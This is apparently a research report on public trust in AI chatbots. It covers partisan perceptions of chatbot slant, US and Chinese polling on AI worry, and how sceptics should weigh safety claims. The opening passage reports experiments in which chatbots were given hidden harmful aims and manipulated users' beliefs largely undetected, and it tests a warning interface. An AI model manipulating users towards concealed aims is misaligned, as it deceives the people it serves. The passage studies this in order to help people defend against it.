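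Participants rated how far they agreed with such a belief, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, in one direction or the other. That figure overstates the effect of hidden aims, because it includes people whose chatbot had none and counts movement away from the aim as well as towards it. A better measure is the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief, which were about twice as high for people whose chatbot had a harmful aim.

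The conversations did contain signs of manipulation. Trained raters who knew what to look for almost always gave the versions with hidden aims higher manipulation scores than the ordinary ones. However, the two raters gave the same score on a five-point scale to only 6 of 17 conversations. Automated methods for detecting manipulation did worse at predicting its effect, and nearly all their scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved.

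Ordinary users mostly seem to miss the signs that a chatbot is manipulating them. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with 488 Americans in which every chatbot had a harmful hidden aim. Half the participants saw a normal chat window. The other half used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label marked each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

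| Average result | No warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| "I trust this conversational partner had good intentions" (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Rise in confidence in one's own belief (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |

The midpoint of the 1–7 scale is 4, so people without warnings tended to trust the intentions of a chatbot that the researchers had set up to work against them. They rated its advice as only slightly biased. They also became more confident in their beliefs, even though the chatbot had shifted those beliefs by 15 points.

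Warnings made people doubt the chatbot's motives, but they rarely raised those doubts in the chat. The researchers classified 1,927 messages from the warned group. In about 28% of them, people disputed what the chatbot had said, for example by asking for citations. They challenged its intentions in fewer than 5% and showed no resistance in roughly 40%. The warned group's intention to act on the advice also fell by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics.

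The warnings in this experiment were much better than any a real user could get, because the software read the chatbot's plan for each reply, including the tactic it had selected. When two of the researchers tried to label tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Warned participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

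A more basic limitation is that no participant received warnings about an honest chatbot, so we cannot tell whether the warnings help people distinguish good advice from bad or just make them suspicious. There is some sign of general suspicion, because both groups rated AI assistants as a whole lower after the researchers revealed the hidden aim at the end than they had before the study.

The two experiments show that if a company gave its chatbot a hidden commercial aim, many users would probably not realise, and believing it had good intentions would not protect them. Neither experiment is evidence that commercial chatbots have such aims.

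### A government or a nation

In China, people who trust their government's handling of AI also trust a Chinese chatbot more. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one. They answered questions about ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the Chinese model discussed earlier for its censorship of topics such as the Tiananmen protests.

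The study measured two kinds of trust on scales from 1 to 5. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the system is competent and reliable. Affective trust is closer to an emotional bond, and the questions covered things like sharing feelings with the system and expecting it to understand. Institutional trust meant trust in the government, especially its AI policies and the officials in charge of them. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on institutional trust.

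| Kind of trust in the chatbot | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People with little trust in institutions rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT about equally. Those with a lot of trust preferred DeepSeek, mainly in their affective ratings. They also rated ChatGPT higher than the low-trust group did, so part of the pattern is that some people are more trusting in general.

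Huang and colleagues suggest that people with high institutional trust see the limits on a domestic chatbot as protection. If so, the chatbot's link to the state reassures them, though it makes foreigners suspicious. But the survey did not ask whom participants thought DeepSeek served, and DeepSeek may have felt warmer to them simply because it writes better Chinese. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that trust in government causes trust in the chatbot. The sample leaned towards students. China also restricts access to ChatGPT, so its users there often rely on workarounds such as virtual private networks and are unlikely to be typical citizens.

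There is less evidence on what Americans think of Chinese models, and even less on what Europeans think. Huang and colleagues cite two surveys in which Chinese and American respondents each trusted their own government most, and their geopolitical rival least, to govern AI globally. Tran and colleagues found that changing the recipient of Americans' chats from the United States to China raised concern by only 0.8 points out of 100, though they had expected Americans to object. The statistical uncertainty allows for an increase of about 2 points, but not a large one. The question was about data from ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how Americans would feel about using a Chinese chatbot. Few Americans use one; in the Elon University poll, 3% of adults had used DeepSeek in the past week, compared with 43% for ChatGPT.

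People who suspect that a Chinese model serves the Chinese state are right about the topics that DeepSeek censors. Their suspicion is a poor guide to DeepSeek's answers on other subjects, as American raters found when they judged its political answers without knowing where they came from.

### A political side

Right-wing media in the United States have covered "woke AI" heavily, so many conservatives may have heard that chatbots favor the left before asking one about politics. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant, the political leaning that people see in a chatbot's answers, when those people could not see which company produced the answers.

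*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), written for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. More than 10,000 Americans compared unlabelled answers and rated their slant. They made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

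One answer about the death penalty, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw it as left-leaning. They saw a Google model's answer as neutral because it gave strong arguments on both sides and said that the states disagree.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a milder one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. On average, answers from Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

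The Democrats' ratings are the best reason to take the result seriously, because if people simply saw bias against their own side everywhere, Democrats should have thought the models leaned right. Other methods give similar results. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with and without background statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters. It found that the answers without them were most like those ChatGPT gave to left-leaning users.

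The researchers also tried to reduce the slant by telling the models to take a neutral stance. The answers then used more words such as "complex" and "balance". Raters saw less slant, thought the answers were better and trusted them more. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted. This doesn't quite prove that people want neutrality, because people may be more inclined to call an answer unslanted if they like it.

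Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as biased and an incorrect one as neutral. He cites a 2024 incident in which Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. The study mostly avoids this problem by asking about values rather than facts, so it cannot show how people would react to a chatbot that states an unwelcome fact.

### The order against "woke AI"

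In July 2025, US President Trump acted on the suspicion of left-wing bias by signing the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025. The order applies to government purchases, so it does not directly regulate the chatbots that the public uses.

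In his essay, Hall objected that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to measure bias themselves and published tests of their models' political balance, but they used their own models as judges. Hall's group found that models' judgements of political balance often differ from what Americans perceive.

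So far the pressure seems to have had little effect on the products the public sees. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a later test by *The Washington Post* in which most of six leading models gave left-leaning answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most skewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both political perspectives in 93% of cases.

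Even after a successful order, people might still disagree about whom a chatbot serves. Someone who distrusts the president could see a newly "neutral" answer as obedience to him, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### When reputation and behaviour differ

People often judge whose side a chatbot is on by who owns it. A conservative might expect Grok to be an ally because Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, has long criticised "woke" AI, and xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. But in the first Stanford study, Republicans and Democrats both rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, and in the later round Grok came out as the most left-leaning. The Decoder reports that Grok still skewed left more often than not in the newspaper's test, as did Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab.

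A model's leanings can differ from its owner's public opinions. The leanings come from the model's training text and from many people's judgements of its replies, and the owner controls these only in part.

DeepSeek shows the opposite mismatch. People who avoid asking it about American politics for fear of Chinese propaganda would have missed answers that American raters in 2025 found about as balanced as any chatbot's. That may no longer be true, because the newspaper's test rated DeepSeek and OpenAI the most left-leaning. The two tests covered different versions and used different methods, so it is unclear whether the model changed.

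A chatbot's reputation can also change without any change to the chatbot itself. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received messages that ChatGPT was biased against their party before they talked with it. Afterwards, both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to call it biased against their side, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The perception of bias also made the chatbot less persuasive. A false accusation of bias could protect people from a manipulative chatbot or stop them from accepting a correct answer.

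Personalisation can hide a chatbot's slant from the user. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, the researchers stored political statements in ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on unrelated subjects. The answers changed to suit the politics the statements implied. A user whose chatbot has adapted like this may think it is fair because it agrees with them. Hall's group asked its questions without such history, so its results describe what a new user sees better than what a long-term user sees.

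When people can see which side a chatbot is on, many choose one that shares their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes two studies in which a left-leaning or a right-leaning bot judged whether headlines were true. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 89% of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64% of conservatives. Moderates preferred the left-leaning bot by three to one. Because participants chose between two partisan bots, these results don't show whether they would have preferred unslanted answers, as people did in Hall's research.

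Political agreement was not a good guide to the bots' accuracy. Both labelled most headlines correctly, and the left-leaning one was slightly more accurate in both studies. Choosing the bot that shared their politics therefore gave conservatives slightly worse fact-checking and liberals slightly better, although liberals had not chosen it for its accuracy.

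## Whether distrust of AI follows party lines

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. By September 2026, Democrats were more worried, by more than 20 points on some questions, although over half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats' greater worry might seem surprising, because Americans of both parties think popular chatbots lean left, and Republicans see a stronger slant than Democrats do.

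### Four kinds of distrust

"Distrust of AI" can mean worry about the technology, distrust of the companies that build it, distrust of the government as its regulator, or disapproval of how the party in power handles it. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, someone who worries that AI will take their job may still trust the president to prevent it.

Polls from 2026 show a partisan gap in each kind of distrust. Two cover worry about the technology. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports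 a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults about their confidence in companies and the government. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better.

| Kind of distrust | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Technology | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
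| Companies | Little or no confidence that they will develop and use AI responsibly | Pew, February | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Government as regulator | Little or no confidence that it will regulate AI effectively | Pew, February | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Party in power | The Democrats would handle AI better | Fox News, April | about 85% | 13% | about 70 |

The 85% figure for Democrats is an estimate. Fox News reported that 51% of all voters, 54% of independents and 13% of Republicans preferred the Democrats. If the sample had an ordinary mix of party supporters, about 85% of Democrats must have chosen their own party to produce the 51% total.

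The last gap is far larger than the others, so party predicts a person's answer to that question much better. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the best guess for AP-NORC's question is "too fast" for members of either party, so knowing a person's party doesn't help. For YouGov's question, guessing "not very serious" for everyone would be right 59% of the time, and knowing each person's party would raise that to 62%. For the Fox News question, knowing the party would raise the success rate from about half to about 85%.

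Most supporters of both parties distrust AI companies, with a gap between the parties. The figures for government show a similar gap, although Republicans were the less confident party in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

### How certain the YouGov gap is

An Economist/YouGov poll usually has a margin of error of about 3.5 points for the whole sample, but the margin for a gap between two parties is larger. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and p₁ and p₂ their shares, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

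1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting a sample to match the population increases the variance. It can be estimated from a published margin of error. Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 adult citizens from 29 May to 1 June and reported a margin of 3.5 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.45 points, and (3.5 / 2.45)² is about 2, so weighting roughly doubled the variance.

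If the September poll was the same size and a third of its respondents, about 530 people, belonged to each party, the margin of error for the gap is 8 points, and the true gap probably lies between 16 and 32 points. With only 300 people from each party, the margin would be 11 points and the range 13 to 35. Chance alone could plausibly explain the gap only if the poll had included about 60 people or fewer from each party, which is far too few for a national poll of this kind.

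YouGov recruits through an opt-in panel, so the sampling error formula is only a rough guide to how wrong its figures could be. The figures also include only people who chose the strongest answer. The 29% leaves out Republicans who think the risks are fairly serious as well as those who think there are none, so the gap may reflect how strongly people feel as much as whether they worry at all.

### Whether the gap grew during 2026

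In the spring, Republicans and Democrats had similar views on the speed of AI. YouGov (2026) found on 9–11 May that 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* puts the figures three weeks later at 71%, 59% and 66%. The 5-point party gap in the second poll has a margin of error of about 8 points, so there may have been no gap.

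AP-NORC's September poll found a 22-point gap between the parties, with a margin of error of about 7 points if a third of the sample belonged to each party. The increase from YouGov's earlier 5-point gap is too large to be sampling error. It could partly come from the change of pollster, since AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov does not. But politics had also changed. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes Trump attacking "so-called doomers" online that month, just after warnings from AI company insiders had made news, so Republicans heard their president dismiss the danger while it was getting public attention.

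In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults wanted human control to be a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The parties differed more over competition with other countries and over environmental harm, which already divided Americans along party lines.

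The same environmental dispute extends to AI through local data centres. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 57% of Democrats opposed building new ones in their area, compared with 38% of Republicans. Among people with jobs, Democrats were also more likely to be at least somewhat worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours (about 51%, compared with 31% of Republicans). The survey took place several months before the September polls, so parts of the gap existed before the argument over "doomers".

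### Which party people trust with AI

Voters strongly favor their own party when they must choose one, but many people choose neither if pollsters let them. Rothschild reports that a September poll of voters by *The New York Times* and Siena put the Republicans narrowly ahead. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) has the Democrats ahead by nine points on 1–5 October. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned polling project, though its other results are close to AP-NORC's.

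| Poll (2026) | Democrats better | Republicans better | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by The Washington Times, 27 February–3 March | 19% | 20% | 33%, plus 24% who saw little difference |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | — |
| Times/Siena, published 15 September | 40% | 42% | — |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Navigator, 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44%, including people who were unsure |

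Neither party has a steady lead on AI. In Navigator's polling, 44% of respondents did not pick either party on the issue, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Some of these people distrust both parties, and others don't know what either would do about AI. Their uncertainty is understandable, since Rothschild says that Trump favours rapid development, that other Republicans are more nuanced, and that the Democrats lack a unified plan.

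AI was the only subject in the Times/Siena poll on which Republicans were ahead, and their two-point lead was within the margin of error. The result varied widely by age. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among people under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women.

People who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI do not necessarily prefer the Democrats on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 31% approved of how he was dealing with AI. In Navigator's, 33% approved and 52% disapproved. In each poll, the share who approved was 10 points higher than the share who trusted the Republicans more on AI, so at least one respondent in ten approved of the president's performance without trusting his party more.

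### When Republicans were the more worried party

Pew has asked nearly every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed almost level since, at 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of just AI, but it had settled on its present wording before the large jump.

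Overall concern about AI has been steady since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions in the two parties. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares them, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| More concerned than excited | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | mid-40s |
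| July–August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate and comes from Tech Brew (2025), which puts the gap in 2021 and 2023 at about 15 points. The 2023 survey covered 11,201 adults (Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023)), so there is little doubt that Republicans were more worried in 2023.

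Age has much too little effect to explain the party gap. In 2023 about 60% of people over 50 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about 46% of younger adults. Republicans are older on average, but if they had 10 percentage points more over-50s than the Democrats, that 14-point difference would produce a party gap of only 1.4 points.

The two trends may still be connected. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In the Times/Siena poll, young adults were the group that most favoured the Democrats on AI, while people aged 45 to 64 leaned clearly towards the Republicans. Separate polls make it hard to tell whether people's politics changed their view of AI or the other way round.

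Control of the White House fits the timing better than age does. Republicans were more worried while Joe Biden was president, and the parties were level within months of Trump's return. The change in confidence in AI companies also fits this pattern. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in them, so the 12-point gap in 2026 is new. By then, several heads of technology companies had become associated with Trump. Navigator found that Elon Musk's net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +31 among Republicans and −20 among all respondents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was unpopular with both groups, at −12 among Republicans and −26 overall.

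The president's party cannot explain all of the change in concern about AI. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was in office, and most of the rise among Republicans happened in the same period. ChatGPT and the news about it probably affected people in both parties, and party affected who stayed worried afterwards.

### The case that polarisation is coming

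Some researchers think the groundwork for a partisan fight over AI already exists. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked who would gain and lose from AI, including how it would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

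The method assumes that the population consists of a few groups, or classes. The researcher does not know who belongs to which class. Within a class, each person has the same chance of giving a particular answer to each question, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. The probability of a whole set of answers is then

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × (p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ × … × pₘₖ)

where πₖ is the share of people in class k, and p₁ₖ to pₘₖ are the probabilities that a member of that class gives each of the m answers. A computer searches for the class sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the answers in the data. Researchers usually repeat this with two classes, three, four and so on, and choose a number that fits well without adding classes that explain little.

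As a made-up example, suppose that 60% of people are in a pessimistic class, where each person has a 90% chance of saying that AI will replace workers and a 20% chance of saying that prices will fall. The other 40% are in an optimistic class, where the chances are 30% and 80%. Someone says that AI will replace workers and that prices will not fall. The probability that a person is in the pessimistic class and gives both answers is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. For the optimistic class, it is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024. The chance that this person is a pessimist is therefore 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.024), or about 95%.

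Borwein and colleagues found four classes of people. One supportive class expects AI to assist workers and lower prices. A class that feels threatened expects consumers to suffer and companies to replace workers to save money. People who feel threatened prefer measures to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems, while the optimists prefer retraining, education funding and help for workers who change industries. Dolan reports that the beliefs line up with existing political preferences, which the researchers see as an opening for politicians who want to turn AI into a party issue.

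This survey is good evidence that people's beliefs about AI form packages, and that the packages matter for policy. It is weaker evidence of polarisation. Latent class analysis can divide a smooth range of opinion into groups, much as clothes sizes divide bodies into small, medium and large, so finding four classes doesn't show that people fall into four distinct groups. The link with party can also be reliable but small. If 40% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's were in the threatened class, the sample would easily be large enough to detect the difference, even though most supporters of both parties would be outside the class.

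The link between party and distrust of AI may not last. If the parties could trade places on worry between 2023 and 2026, people's party does not determine what they believe about AI. The study is more convincing about what politicians could do, and Republicans' reaction to Trump seems the obvious place to look for evidence of that.

Navigator found that Republicans' net favourability towards AI rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October, soon after Trump hosted an AI summit at which he argued that companies should regulate themselves. Republicans may have been following Trump, but September may also have been a bad month for AI's reputation, or a bad sample. The October figure was close to the +17 recorded in December 2025. Older men's net favourability rose even more, from −10 to +12, and also returned to about its December level. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, chance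 could move their net figure by 13 points before any allowance for weighting, and by about 19 with weighting like YouGov's.

### The case that AI is not polarised

Eom and colleagues call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" in their University of Wisconsin survey, published in June 2026. Their figures from October 2025 support that. When asked how risky AI would be for society, 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers.

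Opinions about benefits were also similar: 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers. The report's summary gives 84.2% as the share of Republicans who thought AI at least somewhat beneficial, but its tables add up to 75.6%, almost the same as the Democrats' 75.5%. The 84.2% is the Republican figure for risk, so it is probably a copying error.

In this survey, views of AI's risk to society differed more by age than by party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57.4% put the risk in the top two categories, compared with 44.1% of people aged 65 and over. Party did make a difference to support for federal funding of AI research, which 54.3% of Democrats and 44.6% of Republicans favored, but this gap may reflect attitudes to federal spending and science more than attitudes to AI.

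Other evidence from 2025 also shows little difference between the parties. Pew's June survey found them one point apart, and Tech Brew lists three more sources with similar results, including a University of Maryland survey and a YouGov poll for UMass Amherst. They are unlikely to have all missed a large gap.

The September 2026 polls, however, came eleven months after the Wisconsin figures and show partisan gaps of more than 20 points. The questions differed, so subtracting one gap from the other is unsafe. But the simplest reading is that AI was not a partisan issue in 2025 and became more of one during 2026. A claim that AI is nonpartisan, published in mid-2026 from 2025 data, may already have been out of date.

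The parties are now polarised on the speed of AI in that their average answers differ, but most Republicans and most Democrats are not on opposite sides. Majorities of both say "too fast", including 54% of Republicans. A politician who promised to slow AI down would therefore be agreeing with most of both parties, whereas one who took one party's majority view on abortion or immigration policy would often offend most of the other.

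### Distrust of the establishment

Party may also be the wrong thing to look at. The political scientists Adam Enders and Joseph Uscinski argue that American opinion has an anti-establishment dimension separate from left and right. Grossmann (2021) interviewed them about it in *Conspiracy Beliefs are Not Increasing nor Exclusive to the Right*. They measure it by asking, for example, whether small groups control politics, whether things are really as they seem, and whether all politicians are liars. The answers are uncorrelated with position on the left–right scale, because some people on both sides are disgusted with the whole system.

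Uscinski also says that general conspiracy thinking is no more common on the right than on the left. *On modeling the correlates of conspiracy thinking* (2023) similarly reports that neither party nor ideology uniquely predicted a general tendency to see conspiracies once its model included many psychological traits. Party and ideology were often linked to belief in particular theories that have partisan content or come from one party's leaders, such as those about voter fraud or Barack Obama's birth certificate.

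If distrust of AI works the same way, people who suspect AI companies should also suspect the government and both parties, and they should include Republicans and Democrats alike. Some evidence supports this. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted on AI, more than trusted either one. In the Wisconsin survey, independents were the least likely to expect great benefits from AI (20.0%) and the least likely to support federal funding for AI research (39.2%).

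Independents are a poor stand-in for anti-establishment people, though, since many of them lean towards one party. They also aren't consistently the most suspicious group. In YouGov's September poll, 45% of them called AI's risks very serious, between the two parties' figures, and in the early June poll they were less likely than either party to say AI was moving too quickly.

A more serious difficulty is how quickly worry about AI has changed. Enders and Uscinski found no increase in belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories between March and October 2020, despite the upheaval of the pandemic. They explain this by arguing that people's existing outlook determines which theories they accept. But concern about AI rose by 14 points in about eight months and then moved in opposite directions in the two parties. A stable suspicious outlook cannot explain these changes by itself, though it might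 still explain who holds the more extreme beliefs, such as that a company is hiding a superintelligence.

There is also evidence that conspiracy belief is related to party. *The MAGA movement and political violence in 2024*, a nationally representative survey, found that 33.3% of "MAGA Republicans" (strong supporters of Trump's movement) agreed strongly or very strongly that the government commits or permits terrorism on its own soil and disguises its role. Among people who were neither Republicans nor MAGA supporters, 10.6% did. For a claim that some organisation deliberately spreads diseases, the figures were 40.2% and 9.6%.

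Uscinski explains this sort of finding by arguing that Trump gathered people who already believed in conspiracies, rather than creating new believers. The comparison also leaves out Republicans who are not in the MAGA movement, so it doesn't show a difference between the two parties as a whole. Still, if suspicious people have collected in one party, it is harder to separate party from outlook in a poll, and distrust of AI could look partisan for that reason alone.

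Enders and Uscinski's work also explains how the partisan gap could grow. Enders says that when one party's leaders keep promoting an idea, that party's supporters tend to adopt it, as Republicans did with scepticism about climate change over some 20 years. The belief that companies keep secrets isn't tied to either party, so it could attract suspicious people from both. But Trump has called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax", and if he and other Republicans repeat this for years, it will probably become a Republican belief. Democrats don't yet have an equally clear message to follow.

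A poll could test this by including the anti-establishment questions and the four kinds of distrust in one survey. If outlook matters most, suspicious Democrats and suspicious Republicans should resemble each other more than they resemble trusting members of their own party. Pollsters would also need to allow for expressive responding, because a Democrat may call AI's risks "very serious" partly to criticise a president who says they are not. Asking about AI before any question that mentions Trump would be a simple precaution.

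### Other countries

Most comparisons with other countries are between whole populations. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Republicans and Democrats were one point apart at the time, so their levels of concern were closer to each other than to those in many of these countries.

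Borwein and colleagues included Canada, where different parties compete. Dolan points out that the two countries have similar economies and that people might see AI differently where the social safety net is stronger. Someone who would keep their health care and most of their income after losing a job has less to fear from AI.

China has no competing parties, but in the survey there by Huang and colleagues, people who trusted the government's handling of AI also trusted DeepSeek more. This resembles the pattern in the United States, where Republicans became more confident once their own party was in power. Both findings are correlations, and both governments want rapid AI development. A democracy whose governing party wants to restrict AI would provide a better test. If people take their view of AI from the leaders they support, that party's voters should be more worried about AI than the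 opposition's.

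## How the public judges claims that an AI system is safe

A safety claim is a statement by a developer, an auditor or a government that an AI system's risks are acceptably low. Few people can check such a claim themselves, so they judge it largely by who makes it. Most Americans start out distrusting safety claims from people who run AI companies.

The clearest recent figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll of 1,202 adults, conducted on 24–27 September, had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

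| Subject | Most favourable answer | Second | Third | Least favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot: 3% | Some: 21% | Not so much: 29% | None: 45% |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | None: 11% | Not so concerned: 14% | Somewhat: 35% | Very: 38% |

In the sample, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, 24% had some or a lot, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% were therefore both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100).

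Some of the distrust is about motives. In a March survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes and 47% said no, up from 37% a year earlier. Another 46% said they didn't know enough to judge.

Gallup found that 35% of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, compared with 27% of all adults. Both figures had fallen since 2025, from 41% and 31%. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Democrats are probably more skeptical of OpenAI's reassurances than they were two years ago.

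People also differ over what they want an AI system to be safe from. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own. A company's assurance that its model will not act on its own does little to reassure the first group. It also doesn't address job losses, and Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from those caused by AI. Someone can accept that a model passed its safety tests and still think AI is unsafe for people like them.

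### How far a claim should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. It shows how much a safety claim should change the mind of a listener who doubts the speaker:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × [ P(claim if safe) / P(claim if unsafe) ]

The odds are the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is not, so a 50% belief means odds of 1 and a 75% belief means odds of 3. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the speaker is to call a safe system safe as to call an unsafe one safe.

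Suppose a listener thinks a company would call its system safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.90 if it were not. The claim is then about 1.06 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't, so hearing it raises a 50% belief that the system is safe to only about 51%. If the listener thinks an independent auditor would make the same claim with probabilities 0.95 and 0.30, the ratio is about 3.2 and the belief rises to about 76%.

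The auditor loses this advantage if the listener thinks it is captured, meaning it serves the company it should be checking. The table assumes that a captured auditor approves unsafe systems as readily as the company would. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Speaker, as the listener sees it | Chance of saying "safe" about an unsafe system | Belief after "safe" | Belief if the speaker won't say "safe" |
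|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Auditor, certainly independent | 0.30 | 76% | 7% |
| Auditor, 25% chance of capture | 0.45 | 68% | 8% |
| Auditor, 50% chance of capture | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Auditor, certainly captured | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |

Each speaker approves a safe system 95% of the time, so the differences come entirely from how often each would approve an unsafe one. An auditor that has publicly failed a model gives listeners a reason to lower the 0.30 probability that it would approve an unsafe system. A long list of approvals does not, because a captured auditor would have one too.

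The effect of a safety claim also depends on how likely the listener already thought it was that the system was safe. Someone who begins at 20% ends at 21% after the company's claim and 44% after the independent auditor's, and so still thinks the system is probably unsafe. A determined sceptic can therefore remain unpersuaded by one good audit without being irrational.

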